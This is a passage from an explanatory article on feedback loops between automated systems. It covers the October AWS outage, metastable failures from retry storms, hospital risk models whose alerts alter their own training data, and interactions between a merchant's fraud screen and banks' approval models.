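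That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through its list, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which emptied the database's main address record and left all Enactors unable to apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand and restored them all by 2:25 a.m.

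The outage came from a race condition, in which two programs that adjust themselves happened to act in an order their designers had not allowed for. It was not a feedback loop, because the empty record did not cause a further deviation that enlarged the first one. Fixing the order of the steps would have prevented the whole outage.

#### Server leases: a loop that outlasted its cause

When the database came back, a different problem appeared in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes to keep the lease active. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the database outage. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but physical servers without a lease could not host new virtual servers.

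At 2:25 a.m., the manager began to renew the leases. There were so many that its attempts timed out. Each timeout added work to the queue, and the longer queue made later attempts time out as well. AWS calls this state *congestive collapse*. The address records were correct and the database was working, but the manager could make no progress.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. the manager had renewed every lease. The loop was reinforcing, but it was a self-loop because no second adaptive system had to respond.

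The delay also created a backlog, starting at 6:21 a.m., in the program that sends network settings to new virtual servers, so customers could start new servers but could not always connect to them. Network settings did not arrive at normal speed again until 10:36 a.m. AWS says that one backlog caused the other.

#### Health checks that removed working capacity

The late network settings then made the health checks for AWS's network load balancers unreliable. A separate program checks the equipment behind these load balancers and takes anything that fails out of service. It was bringing new servers into use before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The same equipment could fail one check and pass the next, and each time the result changed, the program removed it from the address records or put it back.

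All this switching increased the checking program's workload. Its checks ran late, which triggered an automatic failover between *availability zones* (separate groups of data centres within the region). The failover took more capacity out of service, and customers got connection errors wherever the remaining capacity was too small for their traffic.

The checking program's results therefore increased its workload, which delayed its later checks. AWS does not say whether the lost capacity caused more failed checks. A loop through the load balancers is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the lease backlog.

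At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled automatic failover, which returned all the healthy equipment to service. AWS says this resolved the connection errors, although network settings continued to arrive late for another hour. The timing suggests that by then the automatic removal of equipment was doing more harm than the fault that triggered it. Engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

Automatic repairs caused trouble in other services too. Lambda runs customers' code on demand. At 7:04 a.m., failed health checks led to the shutdown of some of its servers while EC2 still had trouble providing new ones. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. Because it could not get replacements, some customers' clusters were left partway through the process and could not answer queries even after the database had recovered. Engineers finished restoring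 these clusters at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than a day after they had fixed the address records.

Since the outage, AWS has switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it can fix the race condition. It also plans to test lease recovery and to limit new work according to queue length. It is adding a limit on how much capacity any one load balancer can remove during a failover. This limit seems the most useful precaution against loops, because it reduces the damage from a false health signal, whatever its cause.

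### Metastable failure

The lease backlog fits the pattern of a *metastable failure*, in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern and described it using examples from Facebook. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

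The slides for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) give a simple example. A service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Some background work temporarily reduces its capacity to 600, so requests begin to time out and users' programs resend them, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and an engineer looking for the cause will find nothing wrong with the server.

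Huang and colleagues show that this cannot happen if a system's normal load is less than its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can amplify an overload. If programs may repeat each request once, the load can at most double, so a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second is safe below 500. With two retries per request, the load can triple, and the limit falls to 333. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. At 700 requests per second, the service in the example was working normally but was in what Bronson and colleagues call a *vulnerable state*.

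Companies accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests per second could support a service with 3,000 if a *cache*, a fast temporary store, answers 90% of them. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Requests time out before their results can refill the cache, so the overload continues even after the cache is working again.

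*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to show how the size of a burst of requests can determine whether a server recovers. The server handles three requests per round and has a waiting line with room for ten. If more than four requests are waiting, the excess ones time out and clients send copies, up to three per round. After a burst of eight requests, the model's equations give a waiting line of 8, 5, 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the system recovers. After a burst of ten, the line falls to seven and stays there even if customers send no new requests, because the server removes three requests in each round and three copies arrive.

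In the two-controller example, the loop gain was the same for every deviation, so a test with a small error would have revealed the instability. In the waiting-line model, only large deviations persist, so an engineer could test it many times with bursts of up to eight requests and wrongly conclude that it was stable. The researchers also prove that metastability in such a model requires a feedback loop, but that a loop alone is not enough. An ordinary waiting line without retries always recovers, even though it contains a loop in which requests left over from one round remain in the next.

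#### How often it happens

To find out whether metastable failures occur outside Facebook's examples, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, for a total of 22 at 11 organizations. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to such failures. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

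Retries sustained more than half of the incidents. Engineers' errors, including faulty updates and undetected bugs, triggered about 45%, and sudden increases in load contributed to about 35%. Engineers often fixed the trigger first, for example by undoing an update, but this could not end a failure that no longer depended on the trigger. In more than half of cases they had to reduce the load, as AWS later did with its lease manager.

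These figures show that loops can turn short disturbances into long outages, but they don't measure how often this happens. The researchers looked only at failures serious enough for a public report. The reports were often vague, and the researchers marked some cases as merely plausible. Their count also includes a database cluster that ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity but doesn't meet their own definition, because it recovered by itself when the trigger ended.

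Not all the cases are loops between adaptive systems. At Twitter, the loop ran inside a single service. Longer queues filled the memory, so the service spent more time clearing out unused data, which slowed its work and made the queues even longer. The failure appeared during a test at high load, and the success rate kept falling until engineers reduced the load enough.

#### Parts that stabilize themselves and destabilize each other

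Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) later extended the idea beyond overload in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. They trace metastable failures to a cycle of programs. Each program would recover from a shock alone, but its attempts to recover disturb the next program in the cycle. They prove that, under their assumptions, every metastable failure among such programs requires this kind of cycle. The cycle causes a failure only if the disturbing actions keep happening before the stabilizing ones can take effect.

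In a retry storm, the server wastes much of its time on copies of requests it has already answered. The usual response is to reduce the load. But if the server kept copies in a separate queue and handled original requests first, it would soon answer enough of them for the retries to stop, even if the total load and the server's capacity stayed the same.

The main case comes from the internal report of a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Active servers regularly sent it a short message, called a heartbeat, to show they were working. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one to replace it. After several servers crashed, the number of active servers began to swing up and down, and kept swinging even after the crashed servers recovered.

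The swings occurred because overloaded servers missed heartbeats although they had not crashed, and because servers took much longer to wake up than to go to sleep. When the manager replaced an overloaded server, the cluster immediately lost a working machine and had to wait for the new one. The remaining servers had more work, so they missed heartbeats too, and the manager put them to sleep. By the time the replacements were ready, so many of the old servers were asleep that the new ones were overloaded from the start.

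A missed heartbeat was a proxy for a crash, and it became a poor one just when the cluster was short of servers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite an earlier case of a proxy failing in much the same way as Dressy's. An air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, so a temperature-control program put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, which kept it overheating.

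One proposed redesign of the cluster manager lets a server whose heartbeats have stopped arriving keep running until its replacement has had time to wake up. The delay must be longer than the server's wake-up time plus the time the manager waits for a missing heartbeat. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 seconds for a heartbeat, it should wait more than 70 seconds before putting the old server to sleep. The redesigned manager does not need to detect that overload caused the missing heartbeats.

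The proof that this version always recovers covers a simplified model in which crashed servers eventually return and overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. In a real cluster, a backlog of requests could keep the servers overloaded for some time after enough are active, and engineers would have to measure how long waking up takes under those conditions.

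## Hospitals: risk models that change each other's data

Risk models in a hospital can affect each other through patients' records over months or years, much more slowly than programs in a data centre, which affect each other within minutes through the load on shared machines.

Suppose a patient in intensive care has low blood pressure and worrying blood tests. A model estimates a high risk of kidney injury and alerts the staff, who give fluids, stop a drug that strains the kidneys and check on the patient more often. The injury never happens, so the hospital's record shows dangerous signs followed by a good outcome. The alert was probably right, but a model trained on this record will learn that those signs are less dangerous than they are.

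The record can also mislead a model that predicts a different outcome. Kidney injury sometimes leads to death, so staff who prevented the injury may also have prevented a death. A mortality model trained on the record learns a weaker link between the same signs and dying, even if its developers have never heard of the kidney model. Once staff act on the mortality model's alerts, they will also prevent some kidney injuries. This changes the data used to retrain the kidney model, so each model now affects the other.

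*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) calls such a change in a recorded outcome a *label inversion*. The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. Models that only diagnose a patient's present condition can't cause label inversions, because treatment doesn't change a past diagnosis. But they can still lead to more care for the sickest patients, which weakens the link between severe signs and bad outcomes in the data used to train any later model.

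### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects with the records of 130,000 critical-care admissions at two health systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They trained models on past admissions, then changed a set share of the correctly predicted bad outcomes to good ones, as if staff had acted on the alerts and succeeded. This share, the *effective intervention rate*, ranged from 5% to 75%. A rate of 5% could mean that staff follow half of the correct alerts and a tenth of those interventions work.

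The main results concern *specificity*, the share of patients without the bad outcome whom a model correctly does not flag. After each training, the researchers reset the alert threshold so that the model flagged 90% of the patients with the bad outcome. With the threshold set this way, a less accurate model produces more false alarms.

In the first scenario, a mortality model was repeatedly retrained on records that its own alerts had changed. It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarizes the version of the study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. These are relative losses. In the 2022 preprint, the largest is a fall from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model wrongly flagged 73 out of 100 survivors instead of 56.

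That loss is atypical because it comes from a period in which even a model trained on unaltered records did poorly. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and to 0.41 at a rate of 50%. Most of the decline came in the first one or two retrainings, after which performance roughly levelled off.

The damage is surprisingly large for a rate of only 5%, which may be partly because the simulation also includes neglect. Of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe, 1% suffer the bad outcome because staff pay them less attention. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die and the model's specificity is 0.44, the alerts prevent four or five deaths and neglect adds about four. The added deaths are among patients with mild signs, so the model may need a much lower threshold to keep flagging 90% of deaths. Vaid and colleagues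 say that retraining impairs the model even without neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

In the second scenario, a kidney-injury model is already in use when developers build a new mortality model. The new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The kidney model's alerts prevented 18 deaths at a rate of 5% and 185 at a rate of 50%. The mortality model's specificity was 0.63 on unaltered records, but 0.58 at the 5% rate and 0.54 at the 50% rate, losses of 8% and 15%. Its developers would have trouble noticing this loss because they have no earlier version to compare the model with. The loss is also hard to see in a common summary measure, the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. It fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst.

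In the third scenario, both models run at once, and the problem is outdated predictions rather than training data. Each model bases its prediction on a patient's current condition. If staff change the treatment because of one prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other prediction no longer applies. *Effective accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are both still valid and correct. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, effective accuracy hardly changed. At 75%, it fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for the kidney model and from 0.49 to 0.35 for the mortality model. Overall, the relative losses ranged from 1% to 28%.

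Most of this drop follows from the definition of effective accuracy, which counts every invalid prediction as a failure, even if it would still have proved correct. At the 75% rate, about 25% of the kidney predictions (5,841 of 23,053) and about 30% of the mortality predictions (6,962 of 23,053) became invalid.

None of the scenarios contains the full loop between two adaptive models. The retrained mortality model forms a loop only with itself. The kidney model affects the new mortality model, but nobody acts on the new model's alerts. The two models used together disturb each other but never retrain. The simulation gives evidence for the separate links of the loop, but it doesn't show what would happen if both models retrained for years on records that both had changed.

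#### Updating strategies that fell short

The researchers tried two ways of correcting the training data. One was to add a marker for patients whose alerts staff had acted on, but the models relied too heavily on it, and the retrained model did worse on new patients. The other was to remove those patients, which made bad outcomes, already rare in the data, even rarer.

These corrections mostly restored the retrained mortality model's score on a summary measure that covers all alert thresholds, but not its lost specificity. They helped the new mortality model to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones. Careful tuning and a more flexible type of model reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

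For models used together, Vaid and colleagues suggest applying fewer models to each patient, predicting over shorter periods, or issuing new predictions after every change in treatment. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* acknowledges that new predictions require fresh data, which can be costly or impractical to collect. Since no strategy worked everywhere, the researchers advise developers to simulate a model's updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

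### When retraining helps

Regular retraining worked well in a different simulation. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which emergency patients a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, would admit. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

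Without retraining, the model's forecast of daily admissions was off by 7.4 beds on average. Quarterly retraining reduced the error to 4.5 beds and half-yearly retraining reduced it to 4.0, but the difference between the two schedules was not statistically significant. Specificity rose from 0.91 to 0.95, with almost no change in the share of admissions the model correctly predicted.

The bed error grew over the six years even for the retrained models, and all measures were at their worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave. Each retraining used all earlier data, so a sudden recent change had little effect on the models.

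The two simulations don't contradict each other, because the data changed for different reasons. Nobody used the Perth model in patient care, so it could not affect its own data. Its data changed because patients came with different complaints and returned more often, and the model learned these changes from newer records. Even if a hospital used the model, it would probably affect its data less than a kidney model does, because a bed manager who expects an admission prepares a bed rather than trying to prevent the admission.

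The kidney model's alerts, by contrast, change the risk the model is supposed to estimate. Staff want to know how likely an injury is if they give only the usual care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that a model fitted to records from after the old model's deployment instead estimates the risk when staff are already using the old model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls the resulting error *performative bias*.

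Suppose that 40% of patients with certain signs develop kidney injury under usual care, and that treatment after an alert halves this to 20%. A model alerts staff when it estimates a risk above 25%. Trained on older records, it first estimates a risk of 40%, so staff receive alerts and the injury rate falls to 20%. If engineers then retrain the model on only the latest records, it estimates a risk of 20% and the alerts stop. The injury rate returns to 40%, and the next retraining brings the alerts back. Retraining on all records since the start makes the alerts last longer, but they still stop for one period between retrainings in every four.

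If a new drug had permanently reduced the risk to 20% for everyone, the retrained model would have been right to stop the alerts. The records would show the same signs and lower injury rate in both cases, so an engineer can't choose the right response from the records alone.

Changes from outside also vary in size. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium on several years of past records from two German hospitals. The models' AUROC did not change significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic. Their estimated probabilities became less accurate for sepsis and delirium, but this did not measurably affect the models' usefulness for decisions. Another hospital switched off its sepsis model during the pandemic because the model's alert rate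 had more than doubled. Retraining on a fixed schedule may therefore bring little benefit in one hospital and come too late in another.

#### Why a successful model can look worse

A model's success can lower its measured performance, which may lead a hospital to retrain it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, the patients' blood pressure does not fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

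*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) estimated the size of this illusion in a simulation where the model's true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of bad outcomes that the model caught was off by about 40%, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. The second measure was also misleading when the extra treatment came from another source, such as a new test or a second model. One model can therefore look inaccurate because of another model's alerts. A hospital that retrains whenever measured performance falls would tend to retrain its most effective models, on the data their alerts have changed the most.

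Stable performance doesn't prove that a model is safe either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that keep their accuracy while harming patients. For example, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients will do badly, and the predictions will look correct.

### Evidence from working hospitals

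There appears to be no published case from 2024 to 2026 in which a hospital traced a model's decline to retraining on the effects of its own alerts or another model's. The closest study concerns CHARTWatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to warn staff when patients on medical wards may deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts with staff surveys and chart reviews in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with their later actions.

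The researchers used these observations to set the assumptions of a retraining simulation. In the version closest to the hospital's experience, the effective intervention rate was 10%, and each retraining reduced the AUROC by less than 2%, though the losses added up. In the preprint by Vaid and colleagues, a rate of only 5% reduced it by 9.5% after one retraining. The size of the loss depends heavily on the model, the patients and the assumptions. The Toronto figure deserves more weight as a guide to ordinary wards because it starts from observed behaviour, but it still comes from a simulation, which the researchers ran to help decide whether to retrain CHARTWatch at all.

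Two other studies offer indirect evidence. In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital to show that existing warning systems can lead to paradoxical results when researchers evaluate new models. A hospital's data may therefore be contaminated before it installs its first machine-learning model. By contrast, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report that their models' average AUROC was 94.2% in live use, compared with 94.8% on past records. The difference is no sign of serious trouble, but the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the models were retrained on the live records.

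The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. To identify a case, a hospital would have to know what staff did because of an alert and what they would have done without it, and few records contain this. The loop also can't appear where nobody retrains a model or builds a new one from recent data. The mechanism needs little proof, since any alert that prevents a bad outcome also changes a record, but how much this matters in practice is unknown.

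### Recording which patients a prediction affected

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record how and when staff act on predictions. Developers could then identify the records affected by their own models or by others. According to Mount Sinai, Vaid also calls on government agencies to issue guidelines for such tracking.

This requires the software that delivers an alert to also record whether the clinician acted on it. The preprint says hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had such software, which few are likely to do. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* says recording interventions directly is impractical in most UK healthcare settings because they lack the digital infrastructure.

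It is also hard to decide which patients count as affected. Clinicians in Toronto had already expected about a third of the alerts, so they might have given some of those patients the same treatment without the model, perhaps a little later. An alert may also lead a nurse to check on a patient more often without anyone recording it.

If a hospital knows only which patients had an alert, it may have to exclude all of them from training, even though their data is the most useful for a risk model. Colacci and colleagues instead removed only patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and found that this may help. However, this also removes ordinary false alarms, so the only patients with alerts left in the data are those who had bad outcomes. A retrained model could then overestimate the risk for similar patients.

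Even with complete records, developers would still have to work out how to use them. Ansari and colleagues warn that giving the model the treatment as another input can make matters worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with danger and raise its estimates for the patients whom treatment has made safer. Another option is to train on the earlier prediction as well as the patient's data. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) finds that this gives some insight into how predictions change outcomes, but that the results depend heavily on the rule for turning predictions into decisions.

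A hospital can also run a new model silently at first, without showing its output to staff, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes. The model's own alerts then can't affect the measurements, but alerts from other models still can. Withholding alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients would provide cleaner data, but it might deny those patients better care.

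Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the measurements instead, by estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 30 of them have the predicted outcome, so 30% of the alerts appear correct. If treatment prompted by the alerts prevented another 20 cases, the true share is 50%. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones, even when a second source of extra treatment appeared at the same time.

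The 20 prevented cases are hard to estimate. Doing so requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which assumes that the records include everything that influences both who gets treated and how they fare. Nobody can verify that assumption from the records. The method also covers only models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it would not yet work in a hospital that follows Vaid and colleagues' recommendation to issue new predictions after every change in treatment.

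## Card payments: a merchant's fraud screen and a bank's approval model

When someone pays by card online, the merchant holds some of the records needed to detect a loop between its fraud screen and the bank's approval model, and the bank that issued the card holds the rest. A hospital, by contrast, holds all the records needed to detect a loop between its own models.

The merchant's fraud model gives each purchase a risk score. The merchant then rejects the purchase, sends it to the bank for approval, or marks it for review by an employee. The bank uses its own model to approve or decline the payment. Because reviews cost money, employees look at a marked purchase only after the bank has approved it.

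If the buyer used a stolen card, its owner will eventually notice the charge and dispute it. The bank then takes the money back from the merchant, which is called a *chargeback*. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* (Nanduri, Jia and colleagues, 2020) explains that the bank bears the loss if the fraud happened in a shop, but that online the merchant loses the goods and generally pays a fee as well. Banks are nevertheless more cautious online, approving only 84% of card payments compared with about 96% in shops, because they worry that cardholders who experience fraud will stop using the card.

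The merchant knows the buyer's account, device and delivery address, while the bank knows how the cardholder has used the card elsewhere. They can't share most of this because it is confidential. Neither side normally finds out whether a purchase it refused was honest.

### Fraud labels that arrive late or never

According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a fraud model's labels ("fraudulent" or "honest") often come from the merchant's own investigators and sometimes from card issuers. Li, Liu and colleagues report in *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) that Microsoft's database marks every purchase as honest until a chargeback arrives, which can take up to 12 weeks.

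Recent sales look safer than they are because many chargebacks have yet to arrive. If 1% of a merchant's sales are fraudulent and a quarter of the chargebacks arrive within two weeks, sales from two weeks ago will show a fraud rate of 0.25%. A model that treats this rate as final will estimate that fraud has dropped. If the merchant waits 12 weeks for complete labels, it trains its model on fraud methods that criminals may have abandoned.

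Microsoft compromised by using two models in sequence. It trains the first every week on at least a year of data with confirmed labels. The second takes the first model's score as an input and learns from the latest purchases, including those whose labels may still change.

Other labels are wrong because a reviewer made a mistake. Nanduri and colleagues say that Microsoft also labels a purchase as fraudulent if a reviewer rejected it as fraud. If reviewers reject too many honest buyers, the next model learns to treat similar buyers as suspicious.

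### A looser screen and a more cautious bank

Suppose a merchant receives 10,000 orders a week, 300 of them fraudulent, and loosens its fraud screen. At first the bank declines 8% of the honest orders it receives and 50% of the fraudulent ones. After seeing more fraud from this merchant, the bank declines 14% of the honest orders and 75% of the fraudulent ones.

| Situation | Honest orders sent to bank | Fraudulent orders sent to bank | Honest sales completed | Fraudulent sales completed |
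|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen | 9,400 | 100 | 8,648 | 50 |
| Looser screen, bank unchanged | 9,600 | 200 | 8,832 | 100 |
| Looser screen, more cautious bank | 9,600 | 200 | 8,256 | 50 |

The merchant completes 392 fewer honest sales per week than under the strict screen, because the bank's caution blocks more of them than the looser screen added. The change still looks harmless in the merchant's fraud record, because the number of chargebacks is the same as before.

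The merchant then retrains its model on the completed sales. Since the bank has removed most of the extra fraud, the model may underestimate the risk of the newly accepted orders, and the merchant may loosen its screen again, which would make the loop reinforcing. If the merchant instead notices the lost sales and tightens its screen, the loop is balancing. As with the invented detector and reviewer, one team's metrics can look fine while the combined result gets worse.

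A stricter screen has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues observed that when reported fraud falls, banks and reviewers reject fewer purchases and are likely to miss more of the fraud that reaches them. Reviewers also find fraud harder to recognize when they see less of it. Chargebacks may therefore fall less than the merchant expected, and the merchant could respond by tightening the screen further.

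A merchant strict enough to reject almost all fraud also gets hardly any confirmed examples of fraud with which to train its next model. Nanduri and colleagues warn that the resulting errors could get progressively worse.

### How Microsoft modelled the loop

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information*, included the decisions of banks and reviewers in the merchant's own calculation. For each risk score, their system estimates how likely the bank is to approve a purchase that turns out to be honest, and how likely it is to approve one that turns out to be fraudulent. The expected profit from sending a purchase to the bank is:

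profit = P(approved and honest) × margin - P(approved and fraudulent) × cost

The cost of approving a fraudulent purchase includes the goods and the chargeback fee. A similar formula for manual review accounts for the reviewer's decision and subtracts labour costs. Rejecting a purchase yields zero, so the merchant rejects it if approval and manual review would both lose money.

Suppose a merchant earns $30 on an honest purchase and loses $100 on a fraudulent one. Out of every 100 purchases with a certain risk score, the bank approves 50 that turn out to be honest and 20 that turn out to be fraudulent, and declines the other 30. The expected profit per purchase is 0.5 × $30 − 0.2 × $100, a loss of $5, so the merchant rejects purchases with that score.

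If the bank becomes more cautious and the two shares fall to 45% and 10%, the expected profit becomes $13.50 - $10, or $3.50. So the merchant now sends the bank a kind of purchase it used to reject. Its calculation is correct for that purchase, but leaves out that the extra fraud may make the bank decline more honest purchases later.

In principle, the merchant could choose the decisions that maximize its profit over all future weeks. In practice this is impossible to calculate, because 20 purchases with three options each already allow almost 3.5 billion combinations, and the merchant doesn't know exactly how banks and reviewers will react. Li and colleagues therefore tested three simpler methods:

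- *Naive control* assumes that banks and reviewers behave as they did 12 weeks ago, the latest period with complete labels.
- *Myopic control* also uses the incomplete chargeback rate from two weeks ago to estimate how they behave now. It then chooses the most profitable option for each purchase.
- *Prospective control*, the forward-looking method, adds an estimate of how the current decision will affect later profit.

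For each new purchase, prospective control estimates what the week's chargeback rate would be if the merchant approved, reviewed or rejected it. It uses this rate to predict how banks and reviewers will behave two weeks later, then calculates the profit the merchant would make on a sample of older purchases if they behaved that way. In the field test, this future profit had a weight of 0.12 in the decision.

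### The field test

Li and colleagues compared the three methods with Microsoft's existing system for 14 weeks, using a sample of at most 3% of the purchases in one unit of Microsoft's online business. To find out which rejected purchases were honest, Microsoft let those in the sample go through and waited for chargebacks. This avoided the missing labels that usually distort such comparisons. Microsoft presumably did this only for purchases it had rejected itself, because a merchant can't override a bank's refusal.

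| Method | Change in profit | Change in loss from fraud | Change in loss from rejecting honest buyers | Relative change in chargeback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +$79,962 | -8.48% | +9.49% | -0.72% |
| Myopic | +$97,863 | -7.32% | -4.73% | -1.64% |
| Prospective | +$96,693 | -7.55% | -3.05% | -2.98% |

All three methods did better than the existing system. Prospective control, which looks ahead, earned $1,170 less than myopic control. It reduced the chargeback rate more, though a relative fall of 2.98% would only lower a 1% rate to about 0.97%.

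The test compared the quality of the methods' decisions but left out the feedback loop that motivated the work. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept the banks' and reviewers' decisions on each purchase identical for all methods. Sending less fraud to the banks therefore could not increase the banks' trust and lead to more approvals later, which is the main benefit of looking ahead.

Prospective control may also underweight future losses. Among 1,000 approved purchases, one more fraudulent sale raises the chargeback rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the higher rate makes banks more cautious, it affects every purchase two weeks later, but the formula counts the loss on only one average purchase.

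Part of the gain came from improving Microsoft's own review process, which a company could do without knowing how banks react. The new methods learned that reviewers rejected too many honest buyers, and cut the number of purchases sent for review by 64% to 93%.

Li and colleagues extrapolate the myopic result to about $12.1 million a year for the whole unit, apparently by scaling the sample up to all purchases and the 14 weeks up to a year. This assumes that banks would behave the same way if Microsoft applied the new rules to every purchase, which the feedback loop makes doubtful.

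Microsoft later used the approach more widely. Nanduri and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2018 the bank approval rate rose by 7.7 percentage points and the share of honest purchases that Microsoft wrongly rejected fell by 1.38 points. They also report $75 million in savings from reduced fraud losses. Microsoft introduced new models, input data and decision rules over the same period, so these comparisons over time don't show how much prospective control contributed.

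The researchers worked for Microsoft and were evaluating the company's own system. In April 2019 Microsoft launched a preview of a commercial product based on that system, so it had a financial interest in good results. The data is confidential, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

### What is known about the banks' side

Banks don't publish their approval models, and Li and colleagues treat all banks as a single decision-maker. Microsoft could measure approvals and chargebacks, but it had to infer why approvals changed.

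In their paper on delayed labels, Li and colleagues compared each week's chargeback rate with the share of later purchases that were both approved by a bank and honest. The rank correlation was about -0.7 at a gap of two or three weeks, so high chargeback rates tended to precede a lower share. But a wave of fraud lasting several weeks would also lower this share. The published formula makes the result even harder to interpret because it divides by finally approved purchases, all of which a bank must already have approved.

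Nanduri and colleagues measured the bank approval rate separately and found a correlation of -0.98 with the chargeback rate. They say a rise of one percentage point in fraud lowers bank approvals by about 15 points. This is much better evidence that the two rates move together, but they present the relationship as cause and effect without an experiment to support it.

A wave of fraud could produce the same pattern even if banks never changed their rules. If banks caught $15 of fraud for every $1 they missed, a wave that raised chargebacks by one point would lower approvals by 15 points, even if banks refused no more honest buyers than before. A change in the products Microsoft sold could also have affected both rates. Neither team reports testing whether banks react to a merchant's record, which Microsoft could have done by loosening its screen for cards from a random selection of banks and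 comparing their later approvals with those of other banks.

Even if the 15-point figure is right, it describes only half of the loop. Calculating the loop gain also requires knowing how much a change in bank approvals alters the fraud that the merchant's retrained model lets through.

There is firmer evidence that merchants can influence banks by sending them information. Microsoft shares its risk score and the buyer's approximate location with some banks, whose models can use them as inputs. Microsoft estimates that sharing this information raised American Express's approval rate by another 0.3 percentage points. Sharing the score may reduce wrongful refusals, but it also couples the models more directly, because a change in how Microsoft calculates the score can affect the bank's decisions.

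### Stricter monitoring and automated retries

Since 2025, card networks have tightened some of the rules that connect merchants and banks. For online and other remote payments, Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program adds the number of fraud reports to the number of disputes each month and divides the total by the number of completed payments (Visa, 2025). On April 1, 2026, Visa lowered the ratio it considers excessive for a merchant from 2.2% to 1.5% in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. This threshold applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month.

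According to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026), merchants above the threshold pay $8 per case. Visa sets lower thresholds, starting at 0.5%, for an *acquirer*, the company that connects many merchants to the card network. If an acquirer exceeds its threshold, its merchants with ratios of 0.5% or more pay fines too. Acquirers therefore have a reason to ask even merchants far below 1.5% for stricter screening.

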